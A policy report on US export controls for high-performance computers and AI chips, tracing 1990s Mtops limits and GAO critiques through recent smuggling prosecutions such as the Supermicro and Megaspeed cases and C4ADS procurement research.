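In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exporters could now sell computers of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence to civilian users in tier 3, which included China and Russia. The limit for military users there was 2,000 Mtops. Some computers exported without a licence soon turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Senate subcommittee chairman then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to find out how the administration had chosen its limits.

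GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that the study had been a key element in the decision but lacked empirical evidence for its main claim. Goodman and colleagues had argued that tracking computers below the lower bound would cost too much, but they had never calculated the cost. Their cut-offs for the six factors were vague, and one was a range from 200 machines to several thousand. They also hadn't assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers, although the government had asked them to. Goodman replied that the government didn't collect the necessary data. Officials couldn't explain why the limit for military users was 2,000 Mtops when the study they relied on had said that anything below 4,000 was already uncontrollable.

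The missing cost estimate seems the most serious of these problems. If a computer is uncontrollable when tracking it costs more than the danger justifies, identifying such computers requires at least a rough estimate of both the cost and the danger, and the study had neither. It showed convincingly that control was getting harder, but not that it had become too hard at any particular number of Mtops.

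GAO's own audit, however, found some of the evidence that the study lacked. Exporters had to report the final user of every computer above 2,000 Mtops. One company reported a single reseller, but its staff said it used several and also sold to foreign companies that resold to users it didn't know. Another gave "resale" as the end use of several machines. These cases support what Goodman and colleagues had said about dealers. A third company's contracts required resellers to identify the final customer, which suggests that some exporters didn't know their final users because they chose not to find out.

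The number of machines was also growing fast. American companies exported 3,330 high-performance computers in fiscal 1997, compared with 301 in fiscal 1995, even though the threshold for "high-performance" had risen from 1,500 to 2,000 Mtops. The total for all makers had gone from near the bottom of the vendors' range to several thousand a year. When GAO asked the agencies for cases in which countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers, they had none. This is weak evidence that no such upgrades happened, because the agencies had little means of detecting them.

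GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get equally good computers from suppliers outside American control. GAO found that they mostly couldn't, because American companies dominated the market and their main rivals were in Japan and Germany, which had similar export controls. Commerce called foreign availability an outdated Cold War concept and said that the worldwide availability of computers mattered instead, whoever had made them.

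Goodman and colleagues' lower bound could be right even without foreign rivals. They had found that the best uncontrollable computers were American, and they argued that American companies would lose track of their own products. But the lack of rivals does affect what the government can do. If the only good computers come from a few American companies, officials can ask those companies to keep better records, an option they don't have with an independent foreign supplier.

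### The follow-up study and the rise to 28,000 Mtops

Goodman and Wolcott, now with Patrick Homer, applied the same method in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. There were plenty of military applications, but it was getting difficult to find any that were very important, likely to interest a country of concern, and badly held back without a computer that the government could control.

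They now paid more attention to whether a customer depends on the vendor for support. To address the upgrade problem, they also discussed licensing each computer according to the highest performance its owner could reach by adding processors. GAO recommended that the government evaluate this idea. According to GAO's later record, Commerce and Defense studied a few other options and then dropped the matter.

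When the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, released the new study, it said that the earlier forecast had proved correct. It described that forecast as saying that computers of over 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997. Goodman and colleagues had predicted about 7,500, so the bureau was confirming a much weaker prediction. The bureau added that vendors were selling many new and used systems by mail order and through third parties, the kind of market the two-year rule had anticipated.

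The administration raised the limits three more times in little over a year.

| Announced | Limit for civilian users in tier 3 (Mtops) | Limit for military users in tier 3 (Mtops) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | The 1995 study, though it doesn't explain the 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 | Intel-based computers expected in mid-2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Makers' forecasts for the next six months |
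| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | An eight-processor computer expected in early 2001 |

The administration justified raising the limits in July 1999 by saying that computers below the new limits were so widely available as to be uncontrollable. GAO replied in *Export Controls* (1999) that it couldn't assess this claim, because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Officials said they had used the definition in the Stanford studies, but those studies contained only general factors. Commerce answered that the terms required judgement.

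The limit of 12,300 Mtops depended heavily on that judgement. Officials based it on an eight-processor Intel computer that they expected in mid-2000, with an estimated rating of 12,251 Mtops. Eight-processor Intel machines had only gone on sale in the summer of 1999, and an industry forecast put sales for 2000 at under 200,000, compared with about 550,000 four-processor machines. Three of the largest sellers told GAO that customers had to return to them to have a processor modified before adding it, so owners couldn't upgrade the machines on their own.

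Under the two-year rule, a computer launched in mid-2000 would become uncontrollable in mid-2002. The administration had treated it as uncontrollable in mid-1999, before anyone had bought one. It was no longer using the method of the study it said it relied on, though it may have had good reasons to allow for growth, since earlier limits had quickly gone out of date and each change took time.

In August 2000 the administration set a single limit of 28,000 Mtops for tier 3. It expected computers rated at 26,000 Mtops to be widely available early the next year. The law required it to report on all the militarily significant uses of computers up to the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the administration's report covered 22 such uses, while the 1998 study had identified 172.

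By then clusters had made the limit look arbitrary. A technical committee advising Commerce had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, pointed out that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to do much of the work by hand. Even so, GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective and that Mtops was an outdated measure.

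In 1998 GAO criticised the administration for relaxing controls without proof that they were failing, but in 2000 it said that they had failed. It gave a reason that Goodman and colleagues had described in 1995 but left out of their figures.

### The six factors applied to AI servers

An H200 can do about 34 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or roughly 34 million Mtops. That is over a thousand times the limit of August 2000. A House select committee on China reported in the late 1990s that full three-dimensional models of nuclear warheads needed a million Mtops or more. At least on paper, one H200 could run even those models, so the old upper bound is no longer useful.

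The six factors don't depend on any particular speed, so they can still be used. The table applies them to a server with eight accelerators and to a liquid-cooled rack such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 accelerators. The ratings are this report's own, not published findings, and the figures are approximate.

| Factor | Eight-chip server | Liquid-cooled rack |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Hard to control: about 130 kg, usually air-cooled, fits on a pallet | Easier: over a tonne, needs liquid cooling and about 120 kilowatts |
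| Age | Hard: dealers already trade older models | Easier for now: the first racks are about two years old |
| Scalability | Hard: owners can link many servers | Mixed: owners can link racks, but usually need specialists |
| Units in the field | Hard: hundreds of thousands | Hard: probably tens of thousands |
| Dealer network | Hard: distributors and small resellers | Easier: mostly sold to large data-centre operators |
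| Entry price | Hard: roughly $300,000 to $600,000 | Easier: several million dollars |

The eight-chip server is much like the Silicon Graphics machines of 1995. It even falls on the same side of the price threshold, since $500,000 then is worth roughly $1 million now. The rack is closer to a traditional supercomputer, but far more racks exist. A few very large companies own many of them, which should make them easier to track than their number suggests. Goodman and colleagues gave no weights for the factors, so the ratings can't properly be added up.

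In 1995 the worry about scalability was that a buyer would import a small machine and upgrade it past the limit. Today the problem arises mainly with weaker chips that exporters can sell freely, since a single H200 is already far past the limit of 4,800 TPP. A buyer can link thousands of these weaker chips, much as the cluster builders of the 1990s linked office computers. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres partly deals with this by adding up all the computing power a customer can use, but the basic export rule still rates one chip at a time.

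Taken literally, the framework implies that the limit for AI chips is far too low, because it covers servers that nobody can reliably track. A defender of the controls could answer that advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify spending much more on tracking than anyone would have spent on workstations. The framework can't settle this because somebody still has to estimate the cost and the danger, as GAO pointed out in 1998.

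The two-year rule does not fit recent smuggling well. Nvidia began shipping its B200 in volume around the start of 2025, and US prosecutors allege that smugglers were diverting B200 servers to China from April of that year. Even the one-year lag that Goodman and colleagues considered for some models would have been too long. They expected vendors to lose track of computers gradually, as the first owners sold them. In the B200 case, the alleged smugglers ordered new servers through a front buyer instead of buying them second-hand, so the maker's records named the wrong customer from the start.

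Goodman and colleagues warned that a vendor selling in bulk to dealers might not know where its machines ended up, and that asking for the final user's name only partly solved this problem. But they focused mainly on what vendors forget or never learn, and much less on buyers who lie. A lying buyer has the most to gain from the newest product, which is the one the rule treats as safest.

Early diversion doesn't make the B200 uncontrollable in the sense used in the 1990s studies, however. In those studies, controls could succeed even when some computers got through, as long as the buyers paid much more, waited longer, went without support and risked getting caught. If Chinese buyers are paying close to the November 2026 asking prices for B300 servers, the controls are still costing them a lot.

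Older chips are a problem for the rule too. By June 2026 the price of a used A100 server in China had tripled, even though the A100 was long past its second year and had a busy second-hand market. Under the rule, Chinese buyers should have been able to get one without much trouble. Enforcement and demand seem to have mattered more than the chip's age.

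## Court and enforcement records of diverted machines

In 1996 and 1997, while officials in Washington were still debating export limits measured in Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second), American computers reached two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute. Resellers were involved in all three sales. The computers were new, and the manufacturers got into trouble because of who the customers were.

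### Chelyabinsk, Arzamas and Changsha

In September 1996 Silicon Graphics shipped four PowerChallenge computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main centres for designing nuclear warheads, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. The sale went through Catalyst Silicon Solutions, a Canadian firm that distributed Silicon Graphics products in Moscow. Two of the computers had eight processors and two had four. Adding processors could raise each computer's speed to 4.4 billion operations per second (about 4,400 Mtops).

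That rating was below the 1996 limit for civilian users in Russia but above the one for military users, so whether the sale needed a licence depended on the buyer. Silicon Graphics told the Commerce Department its sale was exempt and the laboratory would use the machines to model water pollution from radioactive substances. Bill Kelly, a vice-president, said the company hadn't known Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site.

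Silicon Graphics could easily have found out what the Chelyabinsk laboratory did. In 1995 the Commerce Department had published a guide to Russian military sites for American exporters, which listed Chelyabinsk's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". Hewlett-Packard and IBM received orders from the same laboratory at about the same time, and both applied for licences, which the White House refused. Silicon Graphics also still knew where its machines were, since it sent upgrades for them in early January 1997. It had the customer's real name but said it didn't know what the name meant. In 2003 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the sale and agreed to pay a $1 million fine.

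IBM had asked for permission to supply computers to Arzamas-16, the other main Russian warhead laboratory, and been refused, so it knew of the problem. In October 1997 the *New York Times* reported that 16 IBM computers had reached the laboratory anyway, by way of Europe. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997) records the responses. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said the US believed these were the computers for which it had refused a licence. The licence applications had said the computers would be used to model groundwater, a purpose much like the one declared for Chelyabinsk. The Russian atomic energy ministry said it had bought the equipment through the usual channels without breaching US controls. IBM's spokesman said the company had tried to recall the computers and had dropped an overseas reseller who refused to cooperate.

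In July 1998 IBM's subsidiary for eastern Europe and Asia pleaded guilty to export violations over the computers and paid a fine of $8.5 million, although IBM's first statement had made it sound like the reseller's victim. A company's first statement about a diversion is therefore weak evidence of what its staff knew.

The Chinese case involved one Sun E5000 server with 14 processors. Sun shipped it to Automated Systems, a Hong Kong reseller, in early 1997, and US investigators found it at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, according to China Economic Review. The institute is also known as the National University of Defense Technology. The server was rated at about 2,700 Mtops, so, like the Silicon Graphics machines, it could legally be shipped without a licence to a civilian user but not to a military one.

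The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) charged a Sun subsidiary in Hong Kong with conspiring with others, including Automated Systems and a second Sun subsidiary, to hide the real customer. In March 1997, when the bureau was already investigating, the Hong Kong subsidiary allegedly caused someone to tell the bureau that the user was "China Scientific Inst." and that the server was for "city electricity". If the allegations are true, some of Sun's staff in Hong Kong knew or suspected who the real customer was, though the company's headquarters in California may not have known.

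Sun settled in 2003, six years after the sale. The parent company paid $269,000 and the two subsidiaries $11,000 each, a total of $291,000 that also covered sales to Egypt. The legal maximum for a single violation was then $11,000. In its settlement, one of the subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it agreed not to deal with the Changsha institute for a year without the government's written consent.

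Congress acted sooner. A defence bill that President Clinton signed in November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country. If any of several agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The law also required the department to check on such computers after delivery. An agency would presumably have objected straight away to a notice naming Chelyabinsk-70, but a notice naming "China Scientific Inst." might well have gone through.

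### The Supermicro indictment

The largest AI-chip case is *United States v. Liaw*, in the federal court in Manhattan. It began with an indictment, a list of charges that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side. The grand jury needs only to find probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Apart from one guilty plea, the details below are prosecutors' allegations.

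In March 2026 they charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom they call a "fixer". The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the scheme step by step:

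1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a South-East Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for itself.
2. The executives and the defendants prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
3. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1.
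4. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

Freifeld (2026) reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that the servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips.

Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They allege that large quantities went at other times too, but the March announcement gives no figure for them. Press accounts usually describe the case as a scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers, but in the announcement that is the value of everything Company-1 bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025.

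At $300,000 to $600,000 per server, $510 million over about three weeks would amount to 850 to 1,700 machines. The department says only that the scheme became more brazen over time. Those involved may also have been rushing to ship before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, though this is a guess. The rule would have required licences for large shipments to much of South-East Asia from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it two days before that date.

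According to the indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Supermicro's compliance staff noticed how much Company-1 was buying, put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could access, and helped produce false leases showing that the firm had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

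The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro machines, for auditors to see at places where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping the real ones. Supermicro's auditors inspected one warehouse in August 2025. The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December, and before it took place, Willy Sun and a broker unpacked some of the same replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies and their boxes.

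An FBI official spoke of "hundreds" of diverted servers when announcing the charges, which fits the low end of the estimate for those three weeks. The group's thousands of replicas suggest that thousands of real servers were missing, and so that a large part of the $2.5 billion worth of servers had left by then. This second estimate is very rough, because the group used some replicas at more than one inspection and may have made more than it needed.

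Willy Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), he admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the charges in March. His plea is the strongest evidence so far that the scheme existed, since a conspiracy needs at least two people, but a jury would still have to decide whether Liaw was one of his partners.

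Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro faces no charges. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the three men had deceived it. Its independent directors opened an investigation. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

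The company's defence is plausible, since prosecutors themselves say the conspirators spent much of their effort deceiving its compliance staff. But Liaw was a director and a senior vice-president when the orders came in. As with Sun Microsystems in Hong Kong, part of the company allegedly knew exactly where the machines were going and kept it from the rest.

### Megaspeed and the new charges of December 2026

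On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one in the same case and adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) also names the Singapore cloud provider Megaspeed "and its customers" among the intended recipients. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

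Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The US attorney in Manhattan, Jamie McDonald, said some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military.

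The most detailed account of the messages between the defendants comes from Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the department's announcement and of press reports. It describes these events in 2025:

- In late February, Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. Willy Sun explained to Liaw that Supermicro didn't have the firm as a customer, since it couldn't get through the compliance checks.
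- Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.
- On about 1 April, Liaw thanked Shao "for bringing big business".
- In July, a month after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list, Liaw told Shao that Supermicro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked him to order 256 quickly.

If the account is right, the business continued after the hold, which gave Liaw a reason to find a company with another name. In this case, the person best placed to find out who was behind the order already knew. Any rule based on a list of customers, including the government's Entity List, can be evaded by using a company that isn't on it.

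It isn't clear how much of the $2.5 billion involved Megaspeed. Company-1 seems to be a different firm. Supermicro says it has blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, but Company-1 was still buying that spring, and its stock was audited in August. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the Japanese company's order went through.

A text message naming the real buyer, if genuine, is strong evidence that Liaw knew. It is weaker evidence about Megaspeed, because a Supermicro executive, a broker and a financier wrote the messages. Prosecutors call Shao's electronics company an affiliate of Megaspeed, which links the messages more closely to Megaspeed. Prosecutors may also have unreleased payment records or messages from Megaspeed's own staff.

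Megaspeed faces no charges. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), the company did not immediately respond to questions about the new indictment, but had said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has systems for complying with US export rules. The indictment refers several times to an "Owner-1" of Megaspeed. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this is Alice Huang, who led the company until 2025. The indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing.

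The charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, had told Congress the week before that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. Supermicro blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting round its compliance process. Liaw's lawyers declined to comment. Shao is a fugitive, probably in China, and it is unclear whether he has a lawyer.

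### Hao Global, Earthmade and the Thai orders

Smaller traders have used simpler methods. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The Justice Department announced their pleas that December, together with the charges against Yuan. It said that between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to misdescribe the goods and hide who was receiving them. Investigators traced more than $50 million of the money behind the scheme to China.

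In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, whose firm, Earthmade Computer, sold servers from City of Industry, California. The US Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with papers that named permissible users. In one deal Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million, about $280,000 each, and had them sent from Los Angeles to Malaysia. One of the other alleged conspirators later admitted to an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Kovar asked Lui and Earthmade for comment but reached only an answering machine.

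According to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Sellers normally pay shipping companies to move their goods, so a shipping company that pays a seller this much is probably passing on someone else's money.

The Thai case is different because the plan failed. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes criminal complaints of March 2026 against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. A complaint comes even earlier in a case than an indictment. An investigator swears to the facts, and a judge decides whether they justify an arrest.

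In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, supposedly for a firm in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate saying they were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order. With a compliance review coming up, he asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China, and that it was "odd" for nobody from the Thai firm to be on the list. The chips' designer then tried and failed to verify the Thai user. The sale fell through, as did English's attempt to order 500 more servers in April for a second Thai company.

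The same sort of check that failed at Supermicro worked here. The Thai group was careless, but it also had nobody inside the seller to help it. Supermicro's compliance staff raised doubts about Company-1 in much the same way, but a co-founder and a general manager allegedly had an answer ready.

| Case | When | Route | Alleged value or quantity | Machines or chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
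| Chelyabinsk-70 | 1996 | Moscow distributor to Russian laboratory | 4 computers | Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge | Maker pleaded guilty, 2003 |
| Arzamas-16 | By 1997 | Through Europe to Russian laboratory | 16 computers | IBM | Maker's subsidiary pleaded guilty, 1998 |
| Changsha | 1997 | Hong Kong reseller to Chinese military institute | 1 server | Sun E5000 | Settled, 2003 |
| Thai orders | 2023–24 | California to Thailand to China, planned | $170 million order and a second order, neither completed | Type not named | Three people charged, March 2026 |
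| Earthmade | 2023–24 | California to Malaysia and Singapore to China | Over $300 million | Type not named | Owner indicted and arrested |
| Hao Global | 2024–25 | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | At least $160 million, including attempts | H100, H200 | Owner and company pleaded guilty, 2025 |
| Supermicro | 2024–25 | United States to Taiwan to South-East Asia to China | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million of it traced to China in spring 2025 | H100, H200, B200 | Willy Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao are fugitives |

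The values in the column do not add up to the amount smuggled, because the Thai figure is for goods that never left, Hao Global's includes attempts, and Supermicro's larger figure covers everything one customer bought.

### Papers, payments and messages

Prosecutors in export cases usually compare the orders, certificates, leases and customs forms, which list a lawful user, with private messages that identify a different one. Investigators can obtain all of these with subpoenas and search warrants, which journalists and researchers don't have. Prosecutors can also offer a defendant a lighter sentence for explaining how the scheme worked.

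Bank records are probably the hardest records to fake. A smuggler can invent a tenant for an empty data centre, but someone in China still has to pay for the servers, and payments for American goods often pass through American banks. Prosecutors say that Company-1's money went through institutions in New York, which also helped make it possible to bring the case in Manhattan.

Messages are important evidence because a criminal conviction under the export statute requires proof that the person acted wilfully, and a false certificate may only mean that the signer believed a lie. In the Thai case, prosecutors have a chat in which Kelly advised English to show the seller more details about his company, and English replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. When Kelly drafted a message inviting partners to supply customers in China, Zheng told him to remove the mention of China. Kelly said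 they had already told other people, and Zheng replied that "no one can hold it as evidence".

Such messages are persuasive evidence, but they skew the record toward cases in which messages survive. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used encrypted applications, yet prosecutors have their messages, perhaps from a seized phone or a participant. Traders who delete their chats or make arrangements in person leave much less to quote. A trader who simply didn't ask questions may leave nothing, and Silicon Graphics' first explanation for Chelyabinsk was that it hadn't asked.

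### What doesn't reach a court

The cases in the table came to light in different ways. Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, announced in January 1997 that his ministry had bought the Silicon Graphics and IBM machines. English drew the seller's attention to his Chinese partner. Company-1 bought so much that it was audited. A buyer who placed modest orders under an unremarkable company name and didn't publicize them would have avoided all of this, and the prosecutions can't be used to estimate how many such buyers there are.

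Prosecutors also need a defendant they can arrest. Each of the four AI-chip cases has at least one who lived or did business in the United States: Liaw and Lui in California, Hsu in Texas, English in Atlanta and Kelly in New York State. Shao and Chang were charged alongside Liaw, and neither is in custody. If a Taiwanese factory ships a server to a Malaysian distributor, who sells it to a Hong Kong broker, US export law still applies, but there may be no defendant and little evidence in the United States. Routes that start in the United States are therefore almost certainly over-represented in court records.

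The record is also out of date. The charges over the Thai orders came 29 months after the first order, and those against Lui came nearly two years after the last payments mentioned in his indictment. In the Supermicro case, charges came three months after the inspection that the dummies were meant to defeat, but the sales date from 2024 and 2025. The newest chip in any of these cases is the B200, so they provide very little information about the B300, which dealers in Shenzhen were offering openly by November 2026.

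The largest gap in these records is how the chips were used in China. Prosecutors only have to show that the goods left, or were meant to leave, without a licence. They do not have to prove how the goods were used. Any ties between Megaspeed's customers and the Chinese military would make military use more likely, as would Shao's missile and radar business. But a company with military contracts can also do civilian work, such as training a chatbot, and no one has published a log, program or witness statement showing what ran on the diverted servers.

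The 1990s cases left the same question open in law. Rubin said that Russia might be allowed to keep the IBM computers if it could show that their use was not military. In the Chelyabinsk case, however, Silicon Graphics had told the Commerce Department that its machines would model polluted water, but Mikhailov, speaking for the buyer, told the press that Russia would use them to simulate nuclear explosions.

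## Purchase notices, trade records and recovered weapons

For many of their purchases, Chinese universities, ministries and army units post a notice inviting suppliers to bid, and usually a second one with the winner and the price. The notices often include the name of the chip, and some include its intended use, which prosecutors seldom need to establish. Customs records and parts from captured weapons are further evidence of where chips go.

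A study published in September by C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public sources, combined Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company ownership records.

### Fifty-six chips in university contracts

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. C4ADS counted only chips named in a document, often in multimillion-dollar contracts that also covered many other products. Many sellers were regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia goods.

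The average is about $30,000 per chip. In June 2026 Chinese buyers were paying at most about $10,000 per chip for used A100 servers, so the 56 chips probably include newer models, or the total includes some of the equipment around them.

A fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives four examples:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications management platform. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.
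- Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s, a version of the A100 made for China, and ten gaming cards to run a container terminal by remote control. It had not yet awarded the contract.
- A Peking University hospital bought an Nvidia network switch, with Dell and Huawei equipment, for medical AI.
- Minzu University, which specialises in ethnic minorities, bought a facial-recognition server for "smart" classrooms.

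Only the first two examples name an accelerator, and only the first of those was a completed award. All four stated purposes are civilian. C4ADS says most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, but any state university has ties to the government, and the defence ties vary a lot. Shanghai Maritime has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state defence group, while C4ADS calls Peking University's ties indirect. The buyers may well do military work on some of their machines, but the contracts don't show it.

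Some of the chips may not have been smuggled. Nvidia sold A100s to China lawfully until 2022 and A800s until late 2023, and Chinese dealers can legally resell both within China. In 2024, Reuters found that ten Chinese organisations had bought restricted chips inside servers from Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte. An expert quoted in IT Brew's *Chinese universities bought banned AI chips* (2024) thought it quite possible that the buyers had got the chips before the ban.

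That explanation doesn't fit the H100 well, because the US government restricted it at about the time Nvidia began shipping it. An H100 in a Chinese university has almost certainly been diverted. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) lists several contracts for H100s, including one in April 2024 under which a Shenzhen company was to supply ten to a research institute in Guangdong. Tsinghua University's contract for H800s, another model that Nvidia had once sold lawfully to China, required delivery within ten working days, which a supplier could hardly promise without stock in or near China.

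An award notice shows that a supplier agreed to deliver, but some suppliers fail to do so. Records of completed purchases are better evidence that the chips arrived. 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* says that Reuters found such records in March 2026. They showed that four universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026. One was the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites. The number of servers was small, but the purchases make it much harder to argue that the controls stop military researchers, at least the better-connected ones.

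### Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one eight-chip server. If each shipment was one such server, the 50 shipments carried about 400 chips.

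Researchers find such shipments in customs declarations, which some countries release and commercial databases compile. The international tariff heading 8471 covers both laptops and AI servers, so researchers search the shipper's description of the goods instead. A search for "H100" misses a shipment described as "computer parts", so the method mostly catches shippers who were careless or thought they had nothing to hide. A shipper can also declare an expensive chip when the box contains something else.

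C4ADS tried this approach in 2024 for a *New York Times* investigation, and also reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents. It found a Vietnamese company that seemed to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company also exported similar hardware. These were probably the same servers, but nobody can be sure without serial numbers.

AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found even less in a separate search. It identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. The shipments averaged about $107,000, so they were more likely small batches of loose cards than complete new servers. One route ran to Suzhou Etron Technologies from a Vietnamese firm that shares its name, so the goods may have stayed within one business. Moving a restricted chip into China still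 requires a licence, even within the same company.

Trade data sometimes reveal much larger shipments. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 of Dell's top AI servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million, more than 20 times the value of all the shipments C4ADS found. The declarations listed the server model, which Dell sells with either Nvidia or AMD accelerators, so they don't show how many of the chips were Nvidia's. But the price of about $270,000 per server suggests that the accelerators were installed.

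### Megaspeed's imports, owners and customers

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider named in the indictment of December 2026, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. That is over 300 times the value of the 50 shipments. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Tom Cotton's office put the company's purchases at nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales for the previous year.

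Customs records show that the hardware arrived in South-East Asia, which was legal if the buyer was eligible. Under the headquarters test, billions of dollars' worth of exports could have been unlawful if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, even if every server stayed in Malaysia.

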